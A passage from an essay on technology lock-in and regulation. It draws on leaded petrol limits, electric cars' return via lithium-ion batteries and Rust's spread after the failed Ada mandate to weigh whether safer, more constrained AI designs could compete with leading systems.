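Older cars could still use leaded petrol, so the EPA also limited how much lead refiners could add. It issued the first limits in 1973 to protect health. Lead producers sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol harmed the public. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for such proof.

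The early limits applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded. A refiner could therefore comply by making more unleaded petrol, without reducing the lead in the rest. In 1982 the EPA switched to a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. It lowered this to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. It still allowed 0.1 grams partly because lead protected the valves of some older engines.

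The 1982 rules also let a refiner that used less lead than the limit sell credits for the difference to one that used more. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter, so each may use 110 tonnes of lead. A modern refinery can remove lead for half a cent a gram, and an old one for two cents. If the modern refinery uses 80 tonnes and sells credits for the other 30, the old one can use 140. The total is still 220 tonnes, but the two companies together save $450,000.

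In 1985 the EPA also allowed refiners to cut lead early and keep the credits for use through 1987. It expected this to save the industry more than $200 million. Trading made the tighter limits easier for small, old refineries to accept, but it also gave companies a reason to misreport. The EPA could compare refiners' quarterly reports with the sales of the few companies that made lead additives. It still found false claims, some by small blenders that had entered the market for credits.

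According to *EPA Takes Final Step in Phaseout of Leaded Gasoline* (1996), American petrol contained about 200,000 tons of lead a year before the phase-down and less than 2,000 tons by 1995, when leaded petrol made up 0.6% of sales. A ban on using leaded petrol in road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

### Lead in people's blood

*Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest and colleagues, 1983) used blood samples from a national health survey to track lead exposure. The average blood lead level fell 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while lead used in petrol fell by about half. Blood lead closely followed the use of leaded petrol over the four years, and changes in the people sampled or in laboratory methods did not explain the drop.

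Blood lead levels kept falling, and Pirkle and colleagues (1994) found in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* that the average dropped by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms, between the surveys of 1976–80 and 1988–91. They attributed most of the drop to the removal of lead from petrol and from the solder in food cans, so unleaded petrol explains only part of it.

Evidence from the first survey helped the EPA justify the much tighter lead limits of 1985. The agency estimated that the benefits for 1986 would be several times the cost. Most of the estimated benefit came from lower blood pressure in adults, which was the least certain part. Even without that part, the estimated benefits exceeded the cost by about $1.3 billion.

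### Coordination and externality

The railways mainly had a coordination problem. Most would have been better off if all had changed together, and once they had, none had a reason to go back. If Congress had repealed the coupler requirement in 1901, the railways probably would not have returned to the link and pin.

A refiner, by contrast, could save money by adding lead no matter how many others had stopped, so the limits had to stay in force. The catalytic converter eventually made them almost unnecessary, because it gave drivers a reason of their own to avoid leaded petrol. A safer AI design would benefit from a similar complement, such as a widely used hospital records system that accepted only recommendations in a form doctors could check.

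Despite this difference, the two mandates had four advantages in common:

| Advantage | Couplers | Unleaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| A visible, countable harm | Deaths and injuries in federal statistics | Lead in blood samples |
| A working substitute | An industry standard, already on 23% of wagons in 1893 | Unleaded petrol, on sale across the country from 1974 |
| A modest loss of performance or money | About $25–30 a wagon, and some early failures | About half a cent a gallon, and possible wear in older engines |
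| Compliance that a regulator could check | Inspectors examined wagons | Officials compared refiners' reports with additive sales |

### Which of these would an AI rule have?

Some harms from AI, such as injuries from driverless cars, are as easy to count as hands crushed by railway couplers. A rule against a disaster that has not happened would have to rely on tests and forecasts, because there are no victims to count. The history of leaded petrol suggests that such a rule is still possible. The EPA set its first limits on lead before it had national blood surveys, and the courts allowed it to. But it set its strictest limits only after the surveys.

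Whether a working substitute exists depends on the task. Interpretable models and bounded systems already exist for many narrow jobs. For general-purpose assistants, Google DeepMind knows of no alternative that comes close to the current approach. A law requiring one would be like a coupler law passed before Janney's patent, and regulators would probably have to keep postponing the deadline.

The loss of performance could also be much larger with AI than with petrol. In the earlier invented example, the bounded system was worth 30% less to a firm than the leading one, compared with an extra half a cent for a dollar's worth of petrol. Drivers widened their filler openings to save a few cents a gallon, so AI buyers would have far more reason to evade a rule or lobby against it. A rule is more likely to succeed in work where the weaker system is nearly as good.

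Regulators could most easily check compliance with limits on what a system can do. For example, an inspector can test whether a program that recommends drug doses can also order the drug. Regulators have no equally simple test of whether people can follow a large model's reasoning, or whether it has goals of its own. A developer can also change software overnight after it passes inspection, whereas a wagon kept the same coupler until somebody replaced it.

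The Safety Appliance Act is a useful model for such a rule. It specified that no worker should have to go between the wagons, and let engineers compete over how to achieve this. It also regulated the hauling of wagons rather than their manufacture, so it applied to any wagon in American interstate traffic, wherever it was built. A rule on the use of AI in hospitals could likewise cover systems from foreign developers. But the rule would not stop those developers from selling a more capable and less safe system in other countries and using the revenue to improve it.

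## How the electric car lost and came back

In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell electric cars, roughly as the Safety Appliance Act had ordered railways to change their equipment. But the railways had a working substitute, whereas nobody yet made a battery good enough for an electric car, and within a few years California had to back down. Yet by 2025 a quarter of the world's new cars were electric, largely because of a battery that manufacturers had first improved for video cameras, phones and laptops.

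For most of its history, the electric car resembled a safer but weaker AI design. It could do less than a petrol car, and much of its benefit, such as cleaner air, went to people other than its owner.

### Why petrol won

American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which 40% ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. By 1914 they were building more than half a million a year, and fewer than 1% were electric.

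The usual explanation for why electric cars lost is that they were worse, because their lead-acid batteries were heavy and took hours to charge. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) questioned this in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They write in Scientific American that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and that in the 1910s the cars averaged about 90 miles on a charge, which was plenty for a day in town.

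Taalbi and Nielsen argue that the electric car lost because the electricity supply spread too late. In 1912 only about one American home in six had electricity, while a driver could buy a can of petrol at a general store and carry a spare. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, Bakker (2021) reports their estimate that electric cars might have reached 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed 20 years earlier. That range is too narrow for the evidence, because nobody knows how petrol cars would have developed against a stronger rival.

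Touring made the shortage of charging points worse, because many early buyers were rich men who wanted to race or explore the countryside, where there was no electricity. Business strategy mattered too. The largest electric car company of the time put its money into city taxis and collapsed in 1907. Henry Ford launched the Model T a year later at $850, and by the mid-1920s Ford had cut the price to under $300.

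Chance is a weak explanation for petrol's early lead. Touring and the lack of electricity explain it better, and mass production then made the lead very hard to reverse. Arthur suggested that luck played a part. A petrol car won a famous race in Chicago in 1895, and in 1914 an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease closed the horse troughs where steam cars took on water. But petrol had already won by 1914, and it also won in France, Germany and Britain.

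Carmakers also used electric car technology to improve petrol cars. From 1912 they added a battery and a small electric motor to start the engine, so drivers no longer had to turn a heavy crank by hand. Easy starting had been one of the electric car's main attractions.

### California's rule and its retreat

California's 1990 rule required electric cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state from 1998, and 10% from 2003. General Motors had already shown a prototype, the Impact, and from 1996 leased about 1,100 cars based on it. The company later took the cars back and scrapped most of them.

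Carmakers fought the rule together, according to *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility* (Eisler, 2017). Eisler cites the historian David Kirsch's theory that one of their tactics was to talk up an imaginary "super battery" as a reason not to sell cars with the batteries they had. In 1996 the regulators dropped the targets for 1998 to 2002, and later let carmakers meet much of the 2003 target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

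The carmakers had a motive for delay, but they also had a real problem. General Motors and Toyota both wanted a new nickel-based battery from a company called Ovonic. Eisler (2021) explains in *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle* that Ovonic had developed the battery for consumer electronics, and adapting it to drive a car was difficult.

The rule did not create a mass market, but it kept engineers working on electric cars. It later also gave new firms some income by letting them sell surplus credits to carmakers that had missed their targets.

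### A battery for cameras and phones

The oil company Exxon developed a rechargeable lithium battery in the 1970s, partly for electric cars, but then gave it up. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, for video cameras. Camera buyers cared about weight and needed little capacity, so they could pay a price per unit of capacity that would have been far too high for a car.

Prices then fell by about 97% in less than three decades, according to Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*. They describe the fall with a learning curve, in which each doubling of cumulative output (everything manufacturers have ever made) cuts the price by the same percentage, known as the learning rate. If P₀ is the price when cumulative output is Q₀, the price at output Q is

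P = P₀ × (Q/Q₀)ᵃ, where the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵃ.

Ziegler and Trancik estimate a learning rate of 20% for all lithium-ion cells between 1992 and 2016, which makes the exponent *a* about −0.32. For cylindrical cells, the type in most early laptops, they estimate a learning rate of 24%.

Suppose a new battery costs $5,000 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) once factories have made 0.01 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of it, and the learning rate is 20%. The starting figures are invented, but the table shows how the price falls to a level carmakers can afford as output grows.

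| Cumulative output | Price per kWh | Phone battery (0.01 kWh) | Car battery (50 kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 GWh | $5,000 | $50 | $250,000 |
| 0.1 GWh | $2,383 | $24 | $119,000 |
| 1 GWh | $1,135 | $11 | $57,000 |
| 10 GWh | $541 | $5 | $27,000 |
| 100 GWh | $258 | $3 | $13,000 |
| 1,000 GWh | $123 | $1 | $6,000 |

If carmakers can use the battery only at $258 per kWh or less, somebody else has to buy the first 100 GWh. Those buyers would spend about $38 billion, which is $12 billion more than the same batteries would cost at $258 per kWh. A government could pay the extra $12 billion, but here phone and laptop buyers pay it because they have no better battery to choose.

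The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Earlier studies of lithium-ion batteries found rates from 14% to 30%. At 14%, the price after 100 GWh would be $674, and at 30% it would be $44.

A learning curve also doesn't prove that output caused the fall in cost. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that the standard version attributes all cost declines to cumulative deployment. In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) compared cells from the late 1990s with cells from the early 2010s. Storing more charge in each cell accounted for about 38% of the fall in cost, and cheaper cathode materials for 18%. They attribute most of the fall to public and private research, especially in chemistry, and less to economies of scale. Sales of phones and laptops mattered partly because they gave companies a reason to pay for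 that research. A niche market that bought many units of an unchanging product would probably have lowered the cost much less.

### From expensive cars to cheap ones

Hybrids came first. Toyota launched the Prius in 1997 with a petrol engine, an electric motor and a nickel-based battery. The car played much the same role as a converter, letting engineers and suppliers gain experience with electric drive while owners kept using petrol stations.

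In 2008 the start-up Tesla began selling a sports car for about $100,000, powered by nearly 7,000 cells of the kind used in laptops. Its buyers wanted rapid acceleration and usually owned another car for long journeys. Tesla used the same approach in larger and then cheaper models. Car batteries soon seem to have had a learning process of their own. Ziegler and Trancik cite Japanese government data in which the price of cells for cars fell considerably faster than most other lithium-ion prices between 2012 and 2015.

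China turned electric cars into a mass market. From 2009 its government subsidised electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles in selected cities, and later extended the subsidies to private buyers. It favoured domestic battery makers for several years and required carmakers to earn credits for electric cars. The two largest battery companies, CATL and BYD, both had roots in phone batteries. The International Energy Agency's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) attributes China's lead to "decades of industrial policy, innovation and scale" and puts its production costs about 35% below those of advanced economies.

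Chinese companies also revived a safer but weaker battery. Lithium iron phosphate cells hold less energy for their weight than the nickel-based lithium-ion cells that most Western carmakers preferred, but they are cheaper and less likely to catch fire. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives average pack prices of $81 per kWh for iron phosphate and $128 for the nickel-based type. Buyers accepted the shorter range for the lower price, and the public got the lower fire risk at no extra cost. An interpretable or bounded AI system would have a similar advantage if it were also cheaper to run.

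### Prices and sales by 2026

The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's annual survey (McKerracher, 2025, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*). By then, electric cars in China had reached the same price as petrol cars in almost every part of the market. They were still more expensive than petrol cars in North America and Europe, where packs cost 44% and 56% more than in China.

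In 2026 the average battery pack price rose to $117 per kWh, from a restated $111 in 2025. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the increase to demand for grid-storage batteries, more expensive materials, Chinese taxes and American tariffs. The average had risen in only one other year since 2010, and the head of the survey told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, that such shocks typically don't change the trend over five or ten years. Prices of packs for battery-electric cars rose only 2%, to $104.

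The sales shares below come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which counts plug-in hybrids as electric. About 65% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025 ran on batteries alone.

| Market | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 97% | Tax exemption for battery-electric cars |
| China | almost 55% | Payments for trading in old cars, larger for electric replacements |
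| Europe as a whole | 28% | Stricter carbon dioxide limits in the EU from 2025 |
| World | 25% | |
| United States | about 10% | Federal tax credits ended in September |
| Japan | under 3% | Carmakers' long focus on conventional hybrids |

Electric cars made up 24% of world car sales in the first half of 2026. The IEA expects 29% for the whole year, and more than 60% in China. Europe grew fastest of the three largest markets. *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that battery-only cars took 23.4% of the EU market in the first ten months of 2026, up from 16.4% a year earlier. *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October* (Nedelea, 2026) reports that they outsold petrol and diesel cars combined that month. The conventional hybrid was still the best-selling type in the EU, with 36%, so the combustion engine survives partly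 in cars that also have electric motors.

Electric cars take much longer to displace other cars on the road than in new-car sales. At the end of 2025, only about 5% of the world's cars were electric.

### What Cowan and Hulten expected

The petrol car still looked secure when *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) listed six things that might end its dominance. Cowan had already studied the light-water reactor, and this paper stressed that lock-in also comes from surrounding industries, such as fuel suppliers and repair shops.

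| Possible way out | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crisis in the existing technology | The energy crisis of 2026 raised sales in many countries, but electric cars already had a quarter of the market |
| Regulation | It achieved little in the 1990s and much more after batteries became cheap |
| Technological breakthrough | Lithium-ion batteries had been on sale since 1991, but took about 20 years to become affordable in cars |
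| Change in taste | Some early buyers paid extra for acceleration, novelty or a green image |
| Niche markets | Electronics came first, then sports cars, buses and taxis |
| New scientific results | Research improved the cells, and evidence on climate change gave governments a reason to pay |

The list was a good one, since all six items contributed something, but a carmaker in 1996 could not have used it to decide what to do. The order mattered a great deal. Regulation and niche markets for cars became powerful only after an unrelated industry had made the battery cheaper. The electric car's return therefore depended partly on other industries, as its earlier lockout had.

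### What turns survival into displacement

Dutch researchers developed a theory of niche management in the 1990s, partly from experiments with electric vehicles. They advised governments to choose a promising technology and let real users try it where it doesn't face full competition. Developers and users learn what needs fixing, and the technology gains suppliers and supporters. The government then enlarges the experiment and, after that, gradually removes the protection.

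Norway came close to following this advice. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) used data from 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, and compared some that received their first charging stations with similar ones that did not. The results fit a network effect in which charging points and electric cars each make the other more attractive, and they support building charging points early. But Norway has too few people to have made batteries cheap by itself. Batteries became cheap mostly through their use in devices such as phones, a niche that nobody managed and that needed no protection because petrol engines could not compete in it.

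Arthur's model shows how large such an outside market has to be, and a small niche next to a huge market is not enough. In the three-to-one example, where a ban let the safer technology B survive but not spread, an ordinary buyer after 1,000 purchases valued A at 85 and B at 31. If each sale of B's main component in another market adds 0.1 to B's value, as a sale of B itself does, B needs more than 540 outside sales to overtake A. If only half the improvement carries over, it needs more than 1,080. The gap also widens by 5 with every further 100 purchases, so even if the full improvement carries over, B needs another 50 outside sales per 100 purchases to keep the gap from growing.

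The outside customers must also want improvements that the main market needs. British dairies ran tens of thousands of electric milk floats in the 20th century, more than enough to keep the technology in use. But a milk float drove slowly from door to door and returned to its depot every day, so dairies had no reason to pay for a lighter battery or a higher speed. Laptop owners wanted batteries that stored more energy for their weight, which cars also need.

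Public research money alone was not enough either. Dugoua and Dumas, writing for the London School of Economics, compare battery cars with hydrogen fuel-cell cars. Governments strongly supported research on both, but fuel-cell cars never sold in significant numbers. One likely reason is that fuel cells had no market like phones and laptops, which paid for early improvements in batteries. Fuel-cell cars also needed hydrogen stations, while many owners of battery cars could charge at home.

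For a bounded AI system, the equivalent of the phone would be a large job that scaled end-to-end systems cannot do, perhaps because they use too much power or because customers must check every step. Doing that job would then have to make the system better at something other buyers also want. A hospital that pays for clearer explanations of X-rays may help other hospitals, but would do little for buyers who want a general assistant. A safer design can also benefit directly by reusing its rival's data and training methods, though the rival keeps those advantages too.

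### Time, money and a slower rival

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, and electric cars took another 34 years to reach a quarter of world sales. Petrol cars kept polluting in the meantime, so a comeback this slow would leave a harm that needs quick action largely unaddressed.

Government support also still mattered after prices had fallen. American sales of electric cars in the last quarter of 2025, just after the tax credits ended, were 45% lower than a year before, although some buyers had bought earlier to get the credit. In New Zealand sales fell by 70% in 2024 after the government removed its discount, and in Canada the electric share dropped from nearly 17% to 11% in 2025, partly for the same reason. Electric cars' gains are more secure in China, where they compete on price, than in countries where they still cost more.

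Established carmakers lost ground in the shift to electric cars. The IEA found that companies which mainly sell combustion cars make about 98% of all combustion cars but only about 55% of electric ones. This gave them a reason to resist the shift, and leading AI developers would have a similar reason to resist a design they did not own.

Lock-in may explain less of the delay than it seems to. Before lithium-ion batteries, an electric car was a poor choice for most drivers regardless of what other people drove, so it might have stayed rare even if petrol had never had a head start. If so, the electric car came back because batteries got much better, and we should not expect a safer AI design to do the same without a comparable source of improvement.

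Finally, the electric car was competing with a technology that was improving slowly. After a century of production, doubling the number of petrol engines ever built would take decades, so they had little left to gain from production experience. Batteries were newer, and their output could double within a few years. Scaled AI systems are also new, and the computation used to train the leading ones grew about fourfold a year in the 15 years to 2024. A safer design that improved as fast as batteries did could therefore still have fallen further behind.

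## Why Rust spread where the Ada mandate failed

Programming languages also have increasing returns. The more people write in a language, the more trained programmers, tools and ready-made components it has. For decades C and its successor C++ led in all three for operating systems and other low-level software, although both allow a dangerous kind of error. The US Department of Defense tried to impose a safer language, Ada, and gave up in 1997. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, spread without a general mandate. By 2025 Google was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to its own code in Android, its phone operating system.

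### Asking for the eleventh item

A program keeps its data in numbered places in the computer's memory. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from four allied countries, explains memory errors with the example of a list of ten items. If a program asks for item 11 without checking that it exists, it may get data from another list. An attacker can use such an error to read secrets, or to overwrite memory and take control of the machine.

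Heartbleed was a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software. An attacker could send a website a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. The site would return the message along with whatever came after it in memory. According to Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025), thieves obtained personal data, including millions of hospital patient records. The patients had no say in which language the programmers used, so their loss was an externality.

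Another common error is using memory after freeing it. For example, one part of a program deletes a customer's record while another part still holds the record's memory address. When the second part reads that address, it may get somebody else's password.

C and C++ permit both errors because they leave memory management to the programmer, which makes programs run faster. Training and testing have not solved the problem. CISA reports that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft recorded between 2006 and 2018.

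### Three ways to prevent memory errors

| Method | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checks while running (Ada) | The program raises an error if it asks for an item outside the list | Some time for each check, and it misses some uses of deleted data |
| Garbage collection (Java) | The program reuses memory only after confirming that nothing still refers to it | Extra memory and processing, and pauses at unpredictable moments |
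| Ownership rules (Rust) | The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code that might use deleted data | Time to learn the rules, and less freedom in how to write a program |

In Rust, each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but not for longer than the owner keeps it. Many parts can read it at once or one part can change it, but not both. The compiler would therefore reject the program with the deleted customer record before anyone could run it. Rust programs still need some checks while they run, for instance to catch a request for item 11.

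Garbage collection adds little overhead on a modern server, but its pauses can matter in a small device or a system that has to react at an exact moment. Java and similar languages became common in business software, while C and C++ remained the languages of most operating systems.

Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" and use it for things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. This makes Rust's restrictions easier to accept, but the compiler can miss mistakes in those blocks.

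### The Pentagon's rule

By a common estimate, the Department of Defense used at least 450 programming languages and dialects in the 1970s. It commissioned Ada to replace many of them and to encourage better engineering, so memory safety was only part of the purpose. In 1983 the department required Ada for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote. Using another language required a waiver.

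The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department requested, found that officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, even though they approved most requests. Yet in 1994 Ada made up only 33% of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages. C, which was never on the department's approved list, made up 22%. Some of this code was probably older than the rule, but the Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

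Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that no Pentagon official had cracked down on managers who did not follow the Ada mandate. Other managers used Ada where it was not cost-effective because they feared looking bad if they asked for a waiver. If everyone had asked, the department would not have had enough experts to judge the requests. The railway coupler law, by contrast, had inspectors and a penalty for each violation.

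### Why programmers kept choosing C

Ada seems to have been a good language for its purpose. The most thorough comparison the National Research Council found covered a large compiler and tools project that used both Ada and C. For each feature, the C code cost 1.37 times as much as the Ada code and had 5.9 times as many defects. But the programmers were unusually capable, and Boeing found no correlation between language and number of problems on its 777 airliner. The Council judged Ada the best choice for weapons and similar systems but admitted that the data were poor. Its committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products.

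If the comparison is right, Ada's safety tax was negative over the life of a program. But the disadvantages came first. Ada was released in 1980, but its early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and good ones took several years to appear. When a new chip came out, the C compiler was usually ready first and the Ada compiler was often last.

Ada also worked badly with software written in other languages. Companies that sold components usually supplied a C interface, and an Ada version might follow months or years later at a higher price. Designers of early Ada systems assumed that all the software on a machine would be in Ada. The 1995 version supported links to other languages, but by then many organisations had rejected Ada and invested in something else.

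Ada's shortage of users discouraged new ones. Fewer than 5% of professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada, and only six of the 53 leading computer science programmes offered courses in it. In two newspapers' job advertisements, Ada accounted for less than 3% of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. The mandate may even have hurt adoption. An executive at a company that sold Ada tools told Keller, who was writing for a defence trade magazine, that many engineers were hostile to Ada because it was compulsory.

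The Pentagon was a dominant software buyer when it commissioned Ada, but the commercial market then grew far larger. Each year there were more commercial products that an Ada project could not easily use. The protected buyers in the worked example of Arthur's model likewise gave up more as the rival technology spread.

The National Research Council recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software, where there were few commercial products, and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support, or else drop the requirement entirely. The department dropped it. In a memo of 29 April, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told the armed services to consider Ada among other languages and ended the need for waivers.

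Ada survived where failures do great damage and developers write much of the software themselves. It made up 70% of the lines of code that developers wrote for the Boeing 777. AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, says more American aerospace and defence programmes are choosing Ada, the related language SPARK, or Rust for uses including flight control and satellites (Unmanned Systems Technology, *AdaCore reports increased adoption of memory safe programming languages*, 2026).

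### How Rust fitted in with existing code

Rust came with a free compiler and good tools, and its programs run about as fast as C programs because they need no garbage collector. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, an Intel article on translating C, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) credit Rust's performance and modern tools with making it suitable for system software.

Rust code can also call C code and be called by it. This interface acts as a converter between the two languages, so a team can rewrite one component in Rust and leave the rest of the program in C. Rust's protection is incomplete in such a program, because an error in the C code can still corrupt memory that the Rust code uses.

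Even so, a team can gain a lot by using Rust only for new code. Suppose new C code adds 100 memory flaws to a program each year, and engineers fix half of all the remaining flaws each year. The total, counted just after each year's additions, levels off at 200. If all new code is then written in Rust and adds no memory flaws, the total falls to 100 after one year, 50 after two and 25 after three, without anyone rewriting old code in Rust.

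Rust was easier to adopt than the automatic railway coupler because a company that writes a new component in Rust makes that component safer at once, whatever other companies do. The coupler did little for one railway until others had fitted it too.

### What Google measured in Android

Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to CPO Magazine. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. That figure covers Google's own code and third-party open-source code across the platform. Vander Stoep published it in November but expected little change by year's end.

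The number of memory vulnerabilities fell too, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not fall only because other flaws had become more common. Together with the shares, this implies that the total also fell, from about 290 to roughly 200. Rust was not the only cause, since Android's developers also write new code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too.

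Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before public release. It compared that rate, 0.2 per million lines, with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

One flaw is very little evidence for estimating a rate. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison also somewhat favors Rust. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) gives the rate of more than one flaw per thousand lines for "many" C and C++ components, such as those that handle media, not for all of them, and people have had longer to search the older code. These problems could make Rust's true advantage several times smaller, but they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

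Rust's unsafe blocks did less damage than critics feared. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as dangerous as C, we would expect about 200 vulnerabilities in them.

Google had expected Rust to improve security, but was more surprised by its effect on productivity. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison covered Google's own Android developers, many of whom used both languages. Google did not assign the work at random, so teams may have used Rust for jobs that suited it. Still, the figures suggest that the safety tax at Google was negative once its engineers had learned Rust.

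### Advice from governments

In 2023, CISA and its partners asked software makers to publish plans for eliminating memory errors, including a date after which they would write all new code in a memory-safe language. They suggested starting with small new projects. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued further guidance with CISA in June 2025 (NSA, 2025). ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the agencies' concession that in some places unsafe languages "remain practical necessities". AdaCore points out that the guidance recommends Ada as well as Rust.

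This guidance was not legally binding, and it came after Rust had begun to spread. Google was already using Rust for sensitive parts of Android in 2022. The guidance may matter more to companies that have not yet switched, because it gives their customers something specific to ask for.

### AI that translates old code

Writing new code in Rust leaves a huge amount of old C in use. Rewriting it by hand is slow, and AI was not much help at first. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reported that the best model solved 15% of the tasks in a test based on 100 C projects, or 37% if it could repair its errors. A specialised system described in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) got 7 of 15 industrial projects from Huawei to compile.

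AI agents then did much larger jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The original was 535,496 lines of Zig, another language without full memory safety. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He estimated that the job would have taken three engineers a year. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts the cost of using agents at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) found that by July the new version appeared to be running on millions of devices.

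GitHub also moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agents to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says the company could not have afforded to produce the resulting 800,000 lines of Rust before AI agents.

Google tried a smaller but more sensitive case, using Gemini to help port to Rust a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, reports that engineers compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images and ran 200 million automated tests with unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory flaw in the C version. By the time outside researchers reported the flaw, Google's systems were already using Rust. The Rust version ran about as fast, and Google could remove the sandbox that had isolated the C version, which reduced delays. But people had to correct some of the AI's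 work, especially where Rust and C met.

These projects suggest that the leading AI systems can make it easier to switch to a safer technology. The projects also depended on a way to check the result. Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked regardless of the programming language, and Google could compare images bit by bit. Nobody has an equally complete test of whether a bounded AI system can replace a general assistant.

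Translating code into Rust also doesn't make it safe immediately. Sumner's team copied the old program's structure closely and planned to reduce the number of unsafe blocks later. At Microsoft, Bae found memory errors even in Rust's own standard libraries, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger (*FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, 2026).

Companies also may not pay to translate the libraries that everyone shares. IFP, an American think tank, proposes using AI to secure 100 million lines of critical code and argues that market forces alone will not do it. Google supports a non-profit that writes Rust replacements for common C libraries, but its contribution is €40,000 a year, according to *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor* (Jonkers, 2026).

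### Did Rust succeed only because it cost so little?

A sceptic could object, mostly rightly, that Rust is no example of a weaker design winning because it is hardly weaker than C++. Garbage-collected languages had offered memory safety for decades, and Android used Java from the start, but Android's engineers kept writing low-level components in C++ until they had Rust. If Rust had run at half the speed, they would probably have stayed with C++.

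But safety checks for this kind of software at first slowed programs down. Rust's designers moved many of the checks from when a program runs to when somebody writes it, so those checks no longer affect its speed. The burden now falls mainly on programmers, who have to learn the rules, and this was hard enough to slow adoption. LeMagIT's *Oui, l'IA agentique accélère le passage à Rust, mais attention aux déconvenues* (2026) reports that the steep learning curve at first limited Rust mainly to technology suppliers, and that AI agents are now changing this.

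Rust's spread therefore gives little reason to expect AI buyers to accept a much less capable product. It better supports trying to eliminate the safety tax through engineering, as proponents of Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own, hope to do.

Rust's designers could define a memory error precisely enough for a compiler to check for it. An AI developer can do something similar for a bounded system by listing the commands it may issue and blocking all others. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful behaviour for a general assistant, so it is much harder to build the check into the design and keep its overhead low.

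## Driverless cars with separate safety layers against end-to-end learning

Harmful behaviour is easier to define for a car than for a general assistant, because most of it ends in a crash, which can be counted. Driverless taxis are also one of the few markets where a more constrained AI design competes with a more fully learned one for the same customers. So far the constrained design is well ahead. Waymo, which uses it and belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Tesla, which uses the more fully learned design, had driven about 2 million by the end of September.

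### From separate modules to one network

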